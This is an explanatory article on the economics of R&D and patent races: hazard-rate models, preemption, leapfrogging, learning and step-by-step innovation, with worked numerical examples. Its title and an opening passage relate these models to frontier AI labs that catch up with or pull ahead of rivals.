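# What innovation-race economics predicts about AI labs when a rival catches up or pulls ahead

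## What is an innovation race, and what makes a firm run faster?

An innovation race, also called a patent race or an R&D race, is a contest in which firms spend money on research and the first to succeed gets most or all of the reward. A patent is the textbook case, because it gives the first inventor the sole right to an invention, and a firm that finishes a week later may get nothing. Firms also race for other rewards. *Optimal Rules for Patent Races* (Judd, Schmedders and Yeltekin, 2002) gives the example of aircraft makers competing to build a military plane to the US Department of Defense's specifications. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006) points out that patents give limited protection in many industries, so inventors rely on secrecy or on large complementary investments that imitators would have to match.

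The sequencing of the human genome was a race of this kind. In *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, Doraszelski (2003) recounts how the company Celera Genomics challenged the Human Genome Project in 1998. The Project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 and sharply increased its pace during 1999. Celera, which had started as the underdog, completed a draft in 2000 and, by his account, won. Economists have built formal models of such contests since the late 1970s, and much of this work is about whether a firm speeds up, slows down or gives up when a rival makes progress.

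The labs that build the most advanced AI systems resemble such racers. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models them as competitors for commercial leadership who each gain by arriving earlier. Their speed also matters for safety. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reports that several heads of American AI firms support pacing, which means deliberately slowing AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists have asked the US government to help develop tools for it.

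### What a firm stands to gain

Gilbert defines the incentive to innovate as the profit a firm can earn if it invests in research, minus the profit it would earn if it did not. A firm that makes $10 million a year today and would make $14 million with a new product gains $4 million, while a newcomer with no sales gains all the profit from the product. So lowering a firm's profit before the innovation can strengthen its incentive, just as raising its profit afterwards can. This explains the escape-competition effect, in which firms with equal technology innovate more when competition is tougher because pulling ahead lets them escape the low profits they earn while level.

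In a race, the prize is the value of winning minus what the firm gets if it loses. If a rival will launch the product when the firm does not, the losing firm earns whatever it can against the new product, so today's profit is the wrong baseline.

Some models have a single prize, which goes to the first firm to make the discovery, and the race then ends. In others the race never ends. *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead* (Hörner, 2004) models two firms that innovate repeatedly, and describes the state of competition by the difference in the number of innovations each has introduced. This difference is the gap, or technological distance, between the leader and the follower. Winning a round of an endless race brings some profit and a better position for the next round, so the value of the prize depends on how the firms expect to behave later. The earliest models avoid this complication by having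 one prize.

### The hazard rate and the first models

Research is uncertain, so extra spending raises a firm's chance of success in any given month but does not guarantee it. Economists express that chance as a hazard rate, which is the probability per unit of time that the discovery happens, given that it has not happened yet. A firm with a constant hazard rate of 0.5 per year waits two years on average and has about a 39% chance of succeeding within the first year. If two firms work independently at constant hazard rates x and y, their rates add, so the first discovery arrives after 1/(x + y) years on average. The firm with rate x makes that discovery with probability x/(x + y).

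Loury (1979), in *Market structure and innovation*, built a model on this basis, as did Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, and Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market structure and innovation*. In the basic set-up, several identical firms pursue the same invention. Each chooses a level of research effort, which determines its hazard rate. The winner collects a prize worth V, and the losers get nothing. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which each firm does the best it can given what the others have chosen.

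Lee and Wilde's version, in which a firm pays for research continuously until somebody succeeds, is the easiest to work through with numbers. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, solves it for a simple cost function: running at hazard rate x costs x²/2 per unit of time, so each further bit of speed costs more than the last. While the race lasts, the firm has an expected inflow of xV (its chance of winning times the prize) and an outflow of x²/2. The race stops at rate x + y, because either firm may end it, and the firm discounts the future at the interest rate r. Adding up all future instants gives the value of being in the race:

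W = (xV − x²/2) / (r + x + y)

The firm chooses the x that makes W as large as possible, which gives x = V − W. The left side is the cost of a little more speed. The right side is what the firm gains from discovery, when it collects the prize V but gives up its place in a race worth W.

With V = 1 and r = 0.1, a lone firm (y = 0) picks a hazard rate of about 0.36, and its position is worth 0.64. If it has an identical rival, each firm picks about 0.70, and each position is worth only 0.30. Effort climbs as the firms reply to each other in turn. The best reply to a rival running at 0.36 is 0.60, the best reply to 0.60 is 0.68, and after a few more rounds both settle at 0.70.

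The rival has this effect because it may take the prize while the firm is still searching. A lone firm that discovers nothing this year loses little more than a year's interest on the prize. With a rival, the value of remaining in the race falls, so the gain from ending it now, V − W, rises from 0.36 to 0.70. The formula adds the rival's hazard rate y to the interest rate r, so a firm facing a rival with a hazard rate of 0.70 behaves like a lone firm whose interest rate is 80% instead of 10%.

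A firm can always quit, so W cannot drop below zero and effort cannot exceed V. The firm's response to a faster rival weakens well before effort reaches that limit. If the rival doubled its hazard rate from 0.70 to 1.40, the firm's best reply would rise only from 0.70 to 0.79.

From the firms' point of view, most of the extra speed is waste. If one owner ran both research programmes, it would set each at about 0.27, and the pair would be worth 0.73. As competitors, they are worth 0.61 together, because each firm considers the prize it might win but ignores that its gain is mostly the other's loss. Loury proved more generally that, with a fixed number of firms, each invests more than the amount that would maximise their joint return. Whether society loses is less clear, because the public often gets more from an invention than the inventor does. Dasgupta and Stiglitz concluded that competition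 in research raises the level of innovation, possibly beyond what is best for society.

How much a rival spurs a firm also depends on how badly the loser fares. *A Dynamic Game of R and D* (Reinganum, 1982) gives imitators a reward and shows that a larger one slows every firm down. More rivals mean more effort when patents are perfect and losers get nothing, but they can mean less effort when imitators are rewarded. In the numerical example, each of two firms runs at 0.42 if the loser receives 0.5. If the loser receives 0.9, each runs at 0.26, which is slower than a firm with no rival, because there is a good chance that the other firm will do the work. A rival makes a firm run faster only if the loser receives less than 0.64, the value of racing alone, because only then does the rival's success leave the firm worse off than when it had the race to itself.

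### When the money goes in at the start

Loury's own model leads to a different conclusion about each firm's effort, entirely because of when firms pay. His firms commit their research budget on the first day, so they spend the same amount however long the race lasts. If we keep the numbers of the example but charge x²/2 once, at the outset, the value of the race becomes xV/(r + x + y) − x²/2. The table compares the two arrangements, using the formulas Vickers sets out.

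| Number of firms | Running costs: hazard rate of each firm | Running costs: average wait for the discovery | Up-front cost: hazard rate of each firm | Up-front cost: average wait for the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 2.79 | 0.40 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.34 |

In the example, a firm works harder when its first rival enters and less hard with each rival after that. Textbook summaries of Loury usually give only the second effect, that more firms means less effort from each. Under Loury's condition, extra effort by rivals raises a firm's own effort as long as its hazard rate exceeds the interest rate plus the combined hazard rate of its rivals. A lone firm's hazard rate of 0.40 is far above the interest rate of 0.10, so it works harder when a rival enters. Once there are two equal firms, neither's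 hazard rate exceeds the other's plus the interest rate, so further competition reduces the effort of both.

If a firm pays for research as the race goes on, a fast rival limits the firm's spending by ending the race sooner. A firm that pays the full cost up front gets no such saving, and its chance of winning shrinks with every entrant. Lee and Wilde showed that changing this one assumption is enough to reverse the effect of rivalry on each firm's investment.

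It is unclear how much the reversal matters. Vickers calls it somewhat misleading to set the two results side by side, because Loury's figure is a total and Lee and Wilde's is a rate per unit of time. A firm can spend faster and still spend less overall if the race is shorter. This happens in the example with running costs, where a lone firm expects to spend 0.179 in total before discounting and each of two rivals expects to spend 0.174. Vickers also sketches a mixed case, surely closer to most real projects, in which a firm buys laboratories at the outset and pays researchers until the race ends. In that case, another competitor can raise or lower each firm's effort. A sturdier prediction is that more firms in the industry mean an earlier discovery, which holds whether firms pay upfront or until the race ends.

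### What a race without memory leaves out

In all these models, a firm's chance of success today depends only on what it spends today. Economists call such models memoryless, and this property makes them easy to solve but limits what they can describe. Suppose the probability that z units of knowledge are not enough for the discovery is e^(−z), and a firm has already gathered u units without success. The probability that another z units will also fail is e^(−(u+z)) divided by e^(−u), which is e^(−z) again. Because u drops out, the firm's past spending doesn't improve its chance of success now, just as earlier rolls of a die don't affect the next one.

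In Reinganum's model, firms can vary their research spending from moment to moment and base it on how much knowledge each has accumulated. In equilibrium, though, their spending depends only on time. It rises as time passes, but Vickers attributes this to two unusual assumptions, that the race has a fixed final date and that the prize keeps its present value however late it is won, while research costs are discounted as usual. If the prize is discounted like the costs and the final date is moved to infinity, her solution becomes the constant rate of spending in Lee and Wilde's model.

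So no firm in these models is ever ahead. A firm may respond to how fast its rival is running, as the worked example shows, but the models don't include how far the rival has got. Vickers concludes that they are not properly models of races, "for in races past efforts do matter". The Human Genome Project's reaction in 1998 and 1999 has no good counterpart in them, at least if Celera's accumulated progress helped provoke it. They also can't predict how effort changes when a gap opens, closes or reverses, which requires a model where past research counts towards the finish.

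Once it does count, a follower's current choices depend on what it expects the leader to do later, so the firms can try to deter one another. Vickers illustrates this with a running race in which running is painful. A runner some way behind may stop trying because they expect the leader to respond to any spurt, and the leader can then finish at a comfortable pace. Giving up for this reason only makes sense if the leader really would respond.

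A Nash equilibrium by itself does not guarantee that. A firm never has to carry out a threat that works, so even an absurd threat can be part of an equilibrium. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) gives an example. Two firms are in a race that would be profitable for one firm alone but would lose money for both if both stayed to the end. The follower threatens to stay no matter what. If the leader believes this, its best reply is to leave, and once it has left, the follower is right to stay. The threat drives the leader out even though the follower would have every reason to abandon it if the leader stayed.

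Later models therefore use a stricter test, subgame perfection, which the economist Reinhard Selten introduced in 1965. A firm's plan must be its best course from every point the race could reach. The test makes no difference in a memoryless race, since Fudenberg and colleagues note that Reinganum's firms would act the same way whether or not they could bind themselves in advance. It does matter in a race with memory, where the laggard's vow fails the test. The leader will be the first to reach the point where staying in is profitable even against a competitor, and both firms can work that out at the start. In the simplest case that Fudenberg and colleagues study, the follower then drops out however small the leader's head start is, a result they named epsilon-preemption.

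## When does a firm that falls behind give up, and when does it chase?

Epsilon-preemption can occur even when the follower could still win. In the race that Fudenberg and colleagues use to derive it, a firm's hazard rate rises with its experience, meaning the total time it has spent on research. All firms work at the same fixed pace, so the follower will have less experience and a lower hazard rate for as long as the leader keeps working. It might still get lucky and make the discovery first.

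### Why a small head start can be enough

Suppose, for example, that the prize is worth 50, research costs each firm 10 a year, and interest is negligible. Each firm must do two years of groundwork with no chance of a discovery, after which its hazard rate of discovery is 0.5 per year. A lone firm expects to work for four years and earn a profit of 10. Two firms that start together expect to work for three years, so each spends 30 for an even chance of winning 50 and loses 5 on average.

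If one firm has a month's head start, the prize still can't support both, so one of them has to leave. Money already spent is gone, so the longer a firm has worked, the less it has left to spend and the more willing it is to carry on. After a little over five months of work, the leader would rather continue than quit even if the follower never left. By then the follower has worked only about four months, and it needs nearly seven to reach the same point. It would lose money by carrying on against a rival sure to stay, so it quits. Since both firms foresee this, the leader stays through its first five months and the follower drops out immediately.

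If the follower had stayed to the end, it would have won about 48% of the time. Fudenberg and colleagues stress that a nearly even chance is not enough to keep a follower in the race if it can never become the favourite. The outcome also depends on the size of the prize. With a prize of 70, both firms in the example would expect a profit and stay.

### When a breakthrough can reverse the order

The argument fails once the follower can leapfrog, which in these models means overtaking the leader in knowledge and becoming the favourite to win. Fudenberg and colleagues allow for this by splitting the research into two stages. A firm must make a preliminary invention before it can work on the final one, and everyone learns immediately when a firm has made the first. A less experienced firm may get lucky in the first stage and take the lead.

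The simplest version has constant hazard rates. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and the interest rate is 5%. First-stage research costs 8 a year and succeeds at a hazard rate of 0.3. Second-stage research costs 10 a year and succeeds at a hazard rate of 0.2. Being alone in the second stage is worth (0.2 × 100 − 10) / (0.05 + 0.2), or 40. If both firms are in the second stage, either may end the race, so being there is worth only (0.2 × 100 − 10) / (0.05 + 0.4), or about 22.2, to each.

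At the start both firms race, because a firm that gets through the first stage can expect a position worth 40 if the other then quits. The other does quit. By chasing, it would have a hazard rate of 0.3 of reaching a position worth 22.2, at a cost of 8 a year, while the leader might finish at any time:

Value of chasing = (0.3 × 22.2 − 8) / (0.05 + 0.2 + 0.3) ≈ −2.4

If the prize is 200 instead, drawing level is worth 66.7, chasing is worth about 21.8, and the follower stays. If it chases, its chance of eventually winning is 30% with either prize (a 60% chance of drawing level, then an even contest). So the same breakthrough can end the competition or leave it running, depending on the prize. A follower expects to spend 8 / 0.3, or about 26.7, to get through the first stage if nothing interrupts it. It chases only if being level is worth more than that, which requires a prize above 110.

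In this example, the leader will stay in the race whatever the follower does, because its position is worth something even against a rival in the second stage.

If experience also raises the first-stage hazard rate, a follower may race only for a limited time. An early breakthrough by the follower would drive the more experienced firm out, but by the time of a later one, that firm would be close enough to its own breakthrough to stay. A breakthrough therefore becomes less valuable to the follower as the race goes on, and the follower may quit at a fixed date even if neither firm has made one. With other parameter values, the follower drops out at the start, as in epsilon-preemption, or stays throughout.

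### When the leader can't see what the follower is doing

Followers can also overtake without luck if the leader sees their work too late. In another model by Fudenberg and colleagues, the first firm to accumulate a set number of units of knowledge wins. Each period, a firm can buy zero, one or two units. Two units cost more than twice as much as one, so a firm without competition would buy one at a time. Each firm knows what its rival bought in earlier periods, but not what it is buying now. A follower one unit behind can therefore draw level by buying two units while the leader buys one.

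Both firms randomise because each could exploit a predictable rival. If the leader always went slowly, the follower would always sprint. If the leader always sprinted, the follower would quit, and then the leader would prefer to slow down. Suppose the prize is worth 100, the leader needs one more unit to finish, and a firm can go slowly by buying one unit for 10 or sprint by buying two for 25. In equilibrium, the leader goes slowly half the time, and the follower sprints 30% of the time and otherwise quits.

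A follower two or more units behind quits at once, because the leader would see it sprint in time to respond. A bigger prize makes level firms sprint over a longer stretch of the race, but it doesn't bring back a follower that is two units behind. In the two-stage race, a bigger prize did bring the follower back, because the follower could still get lucky before the leader finished.

The length of the delay has a stronger effect. If firms learn about each other's work in half the time, the gap at which the follower quits halves, and as the delay shrinks towards zero, any lead becomes decisive. Better monitoring weakens competition in this model because a leader that can watch its rival closely can save money by going slowly and still react to a threat in time.

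### How far ahead is far enough?

The firms in these examples differ only in their progress. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, Harris and Vickers (1985) let them differ in other ways too. Two firms take turns deciding how much to spend on moving towards a finishing line. Vickers's doctoral thesis gives a full account of the model and solves it by working backwards from the finish. Each firm has a maximum distance it could cover in one turn without spending more than the prize is worth to it. If firm A is within its maximum distance of the finish and firm B is not within its own, B can't win, because A would finish at its next turn if B came close. B therefore spends nothing, and A can take its time.

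Repeating the argument further and further from the finish shows that A is safe in some positions and B is safe in others. In the contested positions between them, whichever firm moves first wins by jumping straight to a safe position. (Far enough from the finish, neither firm finds the prize worth pursuing.) Under some plausible conditions, the set of contested positions shrinks to nothing as the turns get shorter. The winner therefore usually behaves as if it had no rival, and a rival can affect only its first move.

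In this model, whether a firm is ahead depends on how far it has to go, how much it values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it does research. In one version of an example from Vickers, speed is the square root of spending and the firms are equally patient. A firm that values the prize four times as highly as its rival then wins even if it starts almost twice as far from the finish, and the rival gives up despite being closer.

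These results are stark largely because the firms face no uncertainty. Each knows exactly how far its money will take it, so neither hopes for a lucky break or fears that its rival will have one.

### How effort changes as the gap opens and closes

When progress is uncertain and firms can choose how hard to work, a firm that falls behind can stay in the race at less than full speed. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1985) adds a halfway point to Lee and Wilde's race. The two halves are equally difficult, and each firm knows immediately when the other has passed the halfway point. The table shows the model's solution with the numbers used earlier for Lee and Wilde's: a prize of 1, an interest rate of 10%, and a cost of x²/2 per year for running at hazard rate x.

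| State of the race | Hazard rate of A | Hazard rate of B | Yearly spending of A | Yearly spending of B | Value of A's position | Value of B's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm is halfway | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Only A is past halfway | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| Both firms are past halfway | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

When firm A pulls ahead of firm B, A speeds up and B halves its spending. If B then draws level, B's spending rises almost eightfold and A's more than doubles. A firm works harder when its next success would add more to the value of its position. For B, success raises that value from 0.05 to 0.30 while it is behind, and from 0.30 to 1 once it is level. A's gain from finishing also grows when B catches up, from 0.47 to 0.70, because A's position is worth less without the lead.

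Grossman and Shapiro proved that the leader in their model always does research faster than the follower, and that both speed up when the follower catches up. They couldn't prove as much about what happens when the gap first opens. The leader has a reason to speed up because it is nearer the prize, and a reason to slow down because its rival is weaker. The follower has less to gain from its next success, but it might speed up in response to a faster leader. In their simulations, across a wide range of costs, prizes and interest rates, the follower never sped up. But they also constructed a case, with only two possible speeds, in which both firms switch to the faster one after the first breakthrough.

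In the table, staying in the race costs nothing, so no firm quits. Grossman and Shapiro's simulations include a fixed cost of staying active, and the follower quits if being level with the leader is worth less than the lowest expected cost of catching up. The two-stage example made the same comparison, between 22.2 and 26.7. The follower is most likely to quit if fixed costs are high, the prize is small, interest rates are high or extra speed is expensive.

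The leader may even want to close the gap itself by selling the follower its halfway result. In the table, the two positions are worth a combined 0.59 while A leads and 0.61 once the firms are level, so both would gain from a sale at the right price. The sale spares B the cost of repeating A's work, but it also starts the most intense phase of the race. Grossman and Shapiro find that the firms are better off without a deal if that phase would be expensive enough.

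Longer races show a similar pattern. In the main model of *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), the leader makes more effort than the follower, and efforts increase as the gap narrows. A firm wins by getting a set number of stages ahead, as in a tug-of-war. In his thesis version of the model, Vickers found that effort falls sharply once one firm takes the lead, though both firms keep making some effort until one has won. The 1987 results also hold, under certain conditions, in a second model where the first firm to complete a set number of stages wins. *Racing Under Uncertainty*, a later version with continuous progress and possibly unequal firms, has a similar discouragement effect in the cases its author could solve exactly.

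Judd and colleagues use "epsilon-preemption" for this softer pattern too, but a discouraged follower that keeps a small programme going can still draw level by luck and restart the contest, unlike a firm that has left. *Racing with uncertainty*, a laboratory experiment designed to test the 1987 model, also gives some reason to doubt the pattern itself, because leaders invested more than followers only when the followers were far behind.

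### When the follower works harder than the leader

In the stage models, work within a stage counts for nothing until the firm completes the stage. Doraszelski instead lets all past research contribute to the chance of success, and the follower often ends up working harder than the leader. He writes a firm's hazard rate as

h = λu + γz^ψ

Here u is the firm's current research effort and z is its stock of knowledge, which grows with effort and may shrink as the firm forgets. The parameters λ and γ set how much current effort and past knowledge contribute, respectively. If γ is zero, the race is memoryless. The exponent ψ determines whether each further unit of knowledge adds as much as the last (ψ = 1), less (ψ below 1) or more (ψ above 1).

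A firm with a large stock of knowledge can spend little today and still have a good chance of success. Doraszelski calls this the pure knowledge effect. For example, if research consists of slow experiments, such as growing cultures of bacteria, a firm may succeed without starting another if it already has many under way, but has to start more if it has only a few.

Doraszelski could not solve the model with algebra, so he computed the firms' strategies for 1,458 combinations of prizes, costs and other parameters, setting aside a few per cent because of numerical problems. In the half with ψ = 1, the follower always spent more than the leader, and the gap always narrowed. Total spending was highest when the firms were unequal, the reverse of what happens in the stage models. The results were more mixed when ψ = 2, because a firm that already knows a lot then gains more from learning more.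 The follower outspent the leader at every gap in only 13% of these cases, but the gap narrowed whatever its size in 68%. The follower can gain ground without spending more because the leader has more knowledge to forget.

A follower can catch up in knowledge and still lose the race. In one of Doraszelski's examples, the follower starts with no knowledge, while the leader starts with 1.5 times the level at which both firms eventually settle. The follower works harder throughout but wins only about 28% of the time. The leader can cut back its effort because it loses little of its advantage by doing so.

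A firm's spending may also depend on its rival's progress, apart from its own. In this model, as the rival learns more, a firm with a small stock of knowledge tends to spend less, while a firm with a large stock tends to spend more. The firm with more knowledge can spend heavily because a rival close to success will probably end the race soon, so the burst of spending costs less than it would in a long race. The size of the prize matters too, as it did in the two-stage example. In one case, multiplying the prize by 100 changed a firm's response from cutting back to spending more.

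Two features of the model favour the chasing firm. A firm that makes no effort spends nothing, so a discouraged follower never has to leave. More importantly, the formula adds current effort to past knowledge, so a firm with enough knowledge can win while doing almost nothing. Doraszelski points out that if the formula multiplied them instead, knowledge would be useless without current effort, and the result would shift back towards leaders working harder. Much of the disagreement between his model and the stage models is therefore about whether a lead replaces current work or makes it more valuable, and in reality it probably does some of both.

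### What a follower learns from a rival's success

The models above assume that firms know how hard the problem is, but real firms often don't. Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, studies a race in which nobody knows the true hazard rate, the rate at which research succeeds. When a rival completes an intermediate stage, the follower is less likely to win, but it also learns that the project may be easier than it feared. If the second effect is larger, the follower may speed up at the point where the earlier models have it slow down or quit.

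The two-stage example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the prize is still 100, but the first stage is either easy, with a hazard rate of 0.5, or hard, with a hazard rate of 0.1. The difficulty is the same for both firms, and they think the two cases equally likely, so the expected hazard rate is 0.3, as before. One firm then succeeds almost immediately. A quick success is five times as likely if the stage is easy, so the other firm now puts the chance that it is easy at five in six, and its expected hazard rate rises to 0.43. It chases, although a firm that knew the hazard rate to be 0.3 would have quit. But if it hasn't drawn level after about two and a half years, it will be pessimistic enough to give up.

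Malueg and Tsutsui (1997), in *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning*, model how firms lose confidence as time passes without a discovery, spend less and may leave the race. In the example, both firms abandon the project after about sixteen months if neither succeeds. If one firm made a breakthrough shortly before then, the other would not chase, because it would already have seen too much failure.

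Rivals' failures are informative too, so adding firms can raise or lower research effort. Malueg and Tsutsui find that, for given beliefs, more competitors tend to make each firm work harder, but they also affect how quickly those beliefs change. In Hussain's *A R&D Race with Dual Uncertainties*, where the invention may be impossible, extra rivals raise research effort early on and lower it later, because several firms failing at once is stronger evidence of impossibility than one firm failing alone.

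Hussain's main illustration is cold fusion. In 1989 Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann, two scientists working at the University of Utah, reported that they had produced energy by nuclear fusion at room temperature. Many other researchers tried to reproduce the result, most failed, and work in the field fell to a low level. The episode suggests that a reported success, even a false one, can draw followers in by convincing them that the goal can be reached, at least until their own failures outweigh the report.

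### Racing in secret

Firms can avoid giving rivals this information by keeping their progress secret. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) studies firms that improve an invention privately and decide when to patent it. Waiting may produce something more valuable, but a rival may file first. Each firm knows its own progress but knows nothing about its rival's except that the rival has not filed yet.

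In the model's equilibria, a firm files for a patent once its invention is valuable enough. That standard falls as the race goes on, because each firm worries more that the other is about to finish. If progress were public, a firm that saw its rival getting close would file earlier, the rival would anticipate this and file earlier still, and both would soon settle for minor inventions. Secrecy slows this process, so firms disclose their inventions later.

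In *Potential competition in preemption games* (Bobtcheff and Mariotti, 2012), firms don't know whether they have a rival, because each enters the race at a random, secret time. Competition in this model neither steadily intensifies nor steadily eases over time, so the worry about a rival need not keep growing. Secrecy again reduces the profit that firms lose by rushing.

Secrecy also protected competition in the race with delayed information, but there it kept a follower in the race by giving it a chance to catch up before the leader noticed. Firms in Hopenhayn and Squintani's model choose only when to stop and file, not how hard to work, so the model can't show whether a discouraged follower would cut its research. It does show that a firm can feel pressure to finish without having seen its rival make any progress.

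## Why might firms that are level invest the most?

In most of the races described so far, firms earn nothing until one of them wins. Many real firms sell products while they work on better ones, and their earnings in the meantime depend on how their technology compares with their rivals'. Models of step-by-step innovation describe this kind of competition, assuming that progress has no end point and that a follower must draw level before it can take the lead. In these models, level firms usually do more research than leaders because they share a market that either could dominate after one more success.

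In most earlier models of economic growth, outsiders made all the innovations, so tougher competition only reduced the reward for success. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) instead assumed that firms already in the market innovate, which allowed for the escape-competition effect. The model was meant to explain why, in British data, patenting was highest at intermediate levels of competition.

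### Two firms, at most one step apart

Each industry in the model has two firms that make identical products. A successful innovation takes a firm one step forward and cuts its production costs by a fixed proportion. The firms are either level or one step apart.

A firm that is one step ahead can charge a price equal to its rival's cost, take the whole market and earn a yearly profit of π₁. The follower earns nothing. Two level firms each earn (1 − Δ)π₁, where Δ measures how tough competition is. At Δ = 0.5 they collude perfectly and split the profit a leader would make, and at Δ = 1 they undercut each other until neither makes any profit.

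So a level firm's profit rises by Δπ₁ when it takes the lead, and a follower's profit rises by (1 − Δ)π₁ when it draws level. Tougher competition increases the gain from taking the lead and reduces the gain from drawing level by the same amount.

Research works much as in Lee and Wilde's race. A firm that spends n²/2 a year on research innovates at a hazard rate of n. This rate is n₀ for a level firm and n₋₁ for a follower. The follower also has a chance of copying the leader's technology for free, at a hazard rate of h, so it draws level at a total rate of n₋₁ + h.

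Let V₁, V₀ and V₋₁ be the values of leading, being level and following, and let r be the interest rate. Then:

rV₁ = π₁ + (n₋₁ + h)(V₀ − V₁)

rV₀ = (1 − Δ)π₁ + n₀(V₁ − V₀) + n₀(V₋₁ − V₀) − n₀²/2

rV₋₁ = (n₋₁ + h)(V₀ − V₋₁) − n₋₁²/2

Each line gives the yearly return on a position. A leader earns a profit but may lose its lead. A level firm earns a smaller profit and pays for research. It may move ahead, or fall behind if its rival succeeds first. A follower earns nothing and pays for research, but may draw level.

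Each firm again increases its speed until the marginal cost, n, equals the value it would gain from success, so n₀ = V₁ − V₀ for a level firm and n₋₁ = V₀ − V₋₁ for a firm one step behind.

The solution is simplest without discounting, when r approaches zero. All three left-hand sides then equal the firm's average yearly profit over the long run, because its starting position stops mattering. Setting the first two right-hand sides equal and substituting the two rules for effort gives

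Δπ₁ = n₀²/2 + hn₀

The follower's effort has dropped out. A leader expects to lose n₋₁n₀ a year because the follower's research may succeed, and a level firm expects to lose the same amount because its rival may pull ahead. Solving for n₀, and then doing the same with the second and third lines, gives the two efforts:

n₀ = −h + √(h² + 2Δπ₁)

n₋₁ = −(h + n₀) + √(h² + n₀² + 2π₁)

A level firm's effort rises with Δ, which is the escape-competition effect. A follower's effort falls as Δ rises, because n₀ rises. This is the Schumpeterian effect, in which tougher competition discourages followers by making catching up less rewarding. Aghion and colleagues found in simulations that their results also hold with a positive interest rate.

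### What tougher competition does to each firm

The table shows the solution when π₁ is 1 and h is 0.4. The last column counts every forward step by either firm, including those a follower makes by copying.

| Toughness of competition (Δ) | Effort of a level firm | Effort of a follower | Average years level | Average years with one firm ahead | Share of time level | Innovations per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
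| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 1.06 | 41% | 1.110 |
| 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 1.21 | 32% | 1.130 |
| 1 | 1.07 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 1.34 | 26% | 1.109 |

As competition goes from weakest to toughest, a level firm's effort rises by 58% and a follower's falls by 36%. The follower's effort never falls to zero, because drawing level gives it a chance to take the lead later, even if drawing level brings no immediate profit.

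Level firms invest more than followers in every row, even the first, where taking the lead and drawing level both add 0.5 to yearly profit before research costs. After those costs, a leader earns 1 a year, a level firm earns 0.27 and a follower loses 0.15, so a firm gains more by taking the lead than by drawing level.

When a follower catches up, both firms do more research. With Δ at 0.75, the follower's effort rises from 0.43 to 0.89, and the former leader's rises from zero to 0.89. Both firms also sped up at this point in Grossman and Shapiro's race, but they did so to win a prize at the finish. Here they do so because they want to stop sharing the market.

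### Why innovation can rise and then fall

In the last column of the table, innovation follows an inverted U, peaking at an intermediate level of competition. This shape arises from the way an industry alternates between having two level firms and having a leader and a follower. Tougher competition shortens the time the firms spend level, because both try harder to get ahead. It also lengthens the time one firm spends in front, because the follower tries less hard to catch up.

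When competition (Δ) rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the period when firms are level shrinks by 0.18 years and the period with one firm ahead grows by 0.14, so the cycle gets shorter. When Δ rises from 0.75 to 1, the level period shrinks by 0.10 years and the other period grows by 0.13, so the cycle gets longer. By then the industry spends about three-quarters of its time with one firm ahead, and during that time tougher competition discourages the only firm doing research.

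Economists use the term "composition effect" for this shift in how often firms are level. In the example, raising Δ from 0.5 to 1 leaves innovation almost unchanged. If industries had stayed level 41% of the time, innovation would have increased to 1.32 a year.

The inverted U in the example is very shallow, with all three totals within 2% of each other. The model therefore predicts who does the research much more sharply than how much innovation results. Exactly half of the innovations are followers catching up, so the best technology available advances only about 0.56 times a year.

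The inverted U also depends on how easily followers can copy. With π₁ still at 1, it appears only if h is between roughly 0.2 and 0.66. Below that range, followers take so long to catch up that tougher competition always reduces innovation. If copying is easier than the range allows, industries return to level quickly, and tougher competition always increases innovation. Within the range, easier copying moves the peak towards tougher competition, from a Δ of about 0.50 when h is 0.2 to about 0.93 when h is 0.6.

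Gilbert, Riis and Riis (2017), in *Stepwise Innovation by an Oligopoly*, also found that the effect of competition on innovation depends on how much of an advantage followers have in catching up. In their version, followers do research more cheaply instead of sometimes copying for free. Without this advantage, much tougher competition lowered innovation by about 10%. When followers paid 40% of the usual research cost, innovation rose by about 5% as competition grew from mild to moderate, then levelled off and declined as competition grew tougher still.

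### What a one-step limit leaves out

The model's assumptions leave the leader no reason to do research. If the leader innovated again, the follower would automatically learn the leader's previous technology and remain one step behind, so the leader's profit would not change. The model therefore provides no evidence that real leaders do less research once they are ahead, and it exaggerates how much research increases when a follower catches up.

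A narrow gap only partly explains level firms' effort. In the table, the effort of two level firms ranges from 0.68 to 1.07, depending on how much profit they can keep while they share the market. When a rival catches up with a leader, the two become level, but this doesn't by itself make competition between level firms tougher. Two level firms with loyal customers, or with products that serve different needs, would have less reason to try to pull ahead than two firms in a price war.

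### When leads can grow

The earlier model in *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2001) lets the leader get any number of steps ahead. It also measures competition differently, by how readily customers would switch between the two firms' products. This measure, α, runs from 0, where a firm's profit doesn't depend on its costs, to 1, where the products are identical and the firm with lower costs takes the market.

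The table applies the paper's profit formulas to an industry where customers spend $100 and each step cuts a firm's costs by about 12%, the step size in the paper's main numerical case.

| Similarity of the products (α) | Profit of each level firm | Extra profit from moving one step ahead | Extra profit from drawing level when one step behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50.0 | $0 | $0 |
| 0.5 | $33.3 | $1.7 | $1.7 |
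| 0.9 | $9.1 | $4.2 | $3.0 |
| 1 | $0 | $11.9 | $0 |

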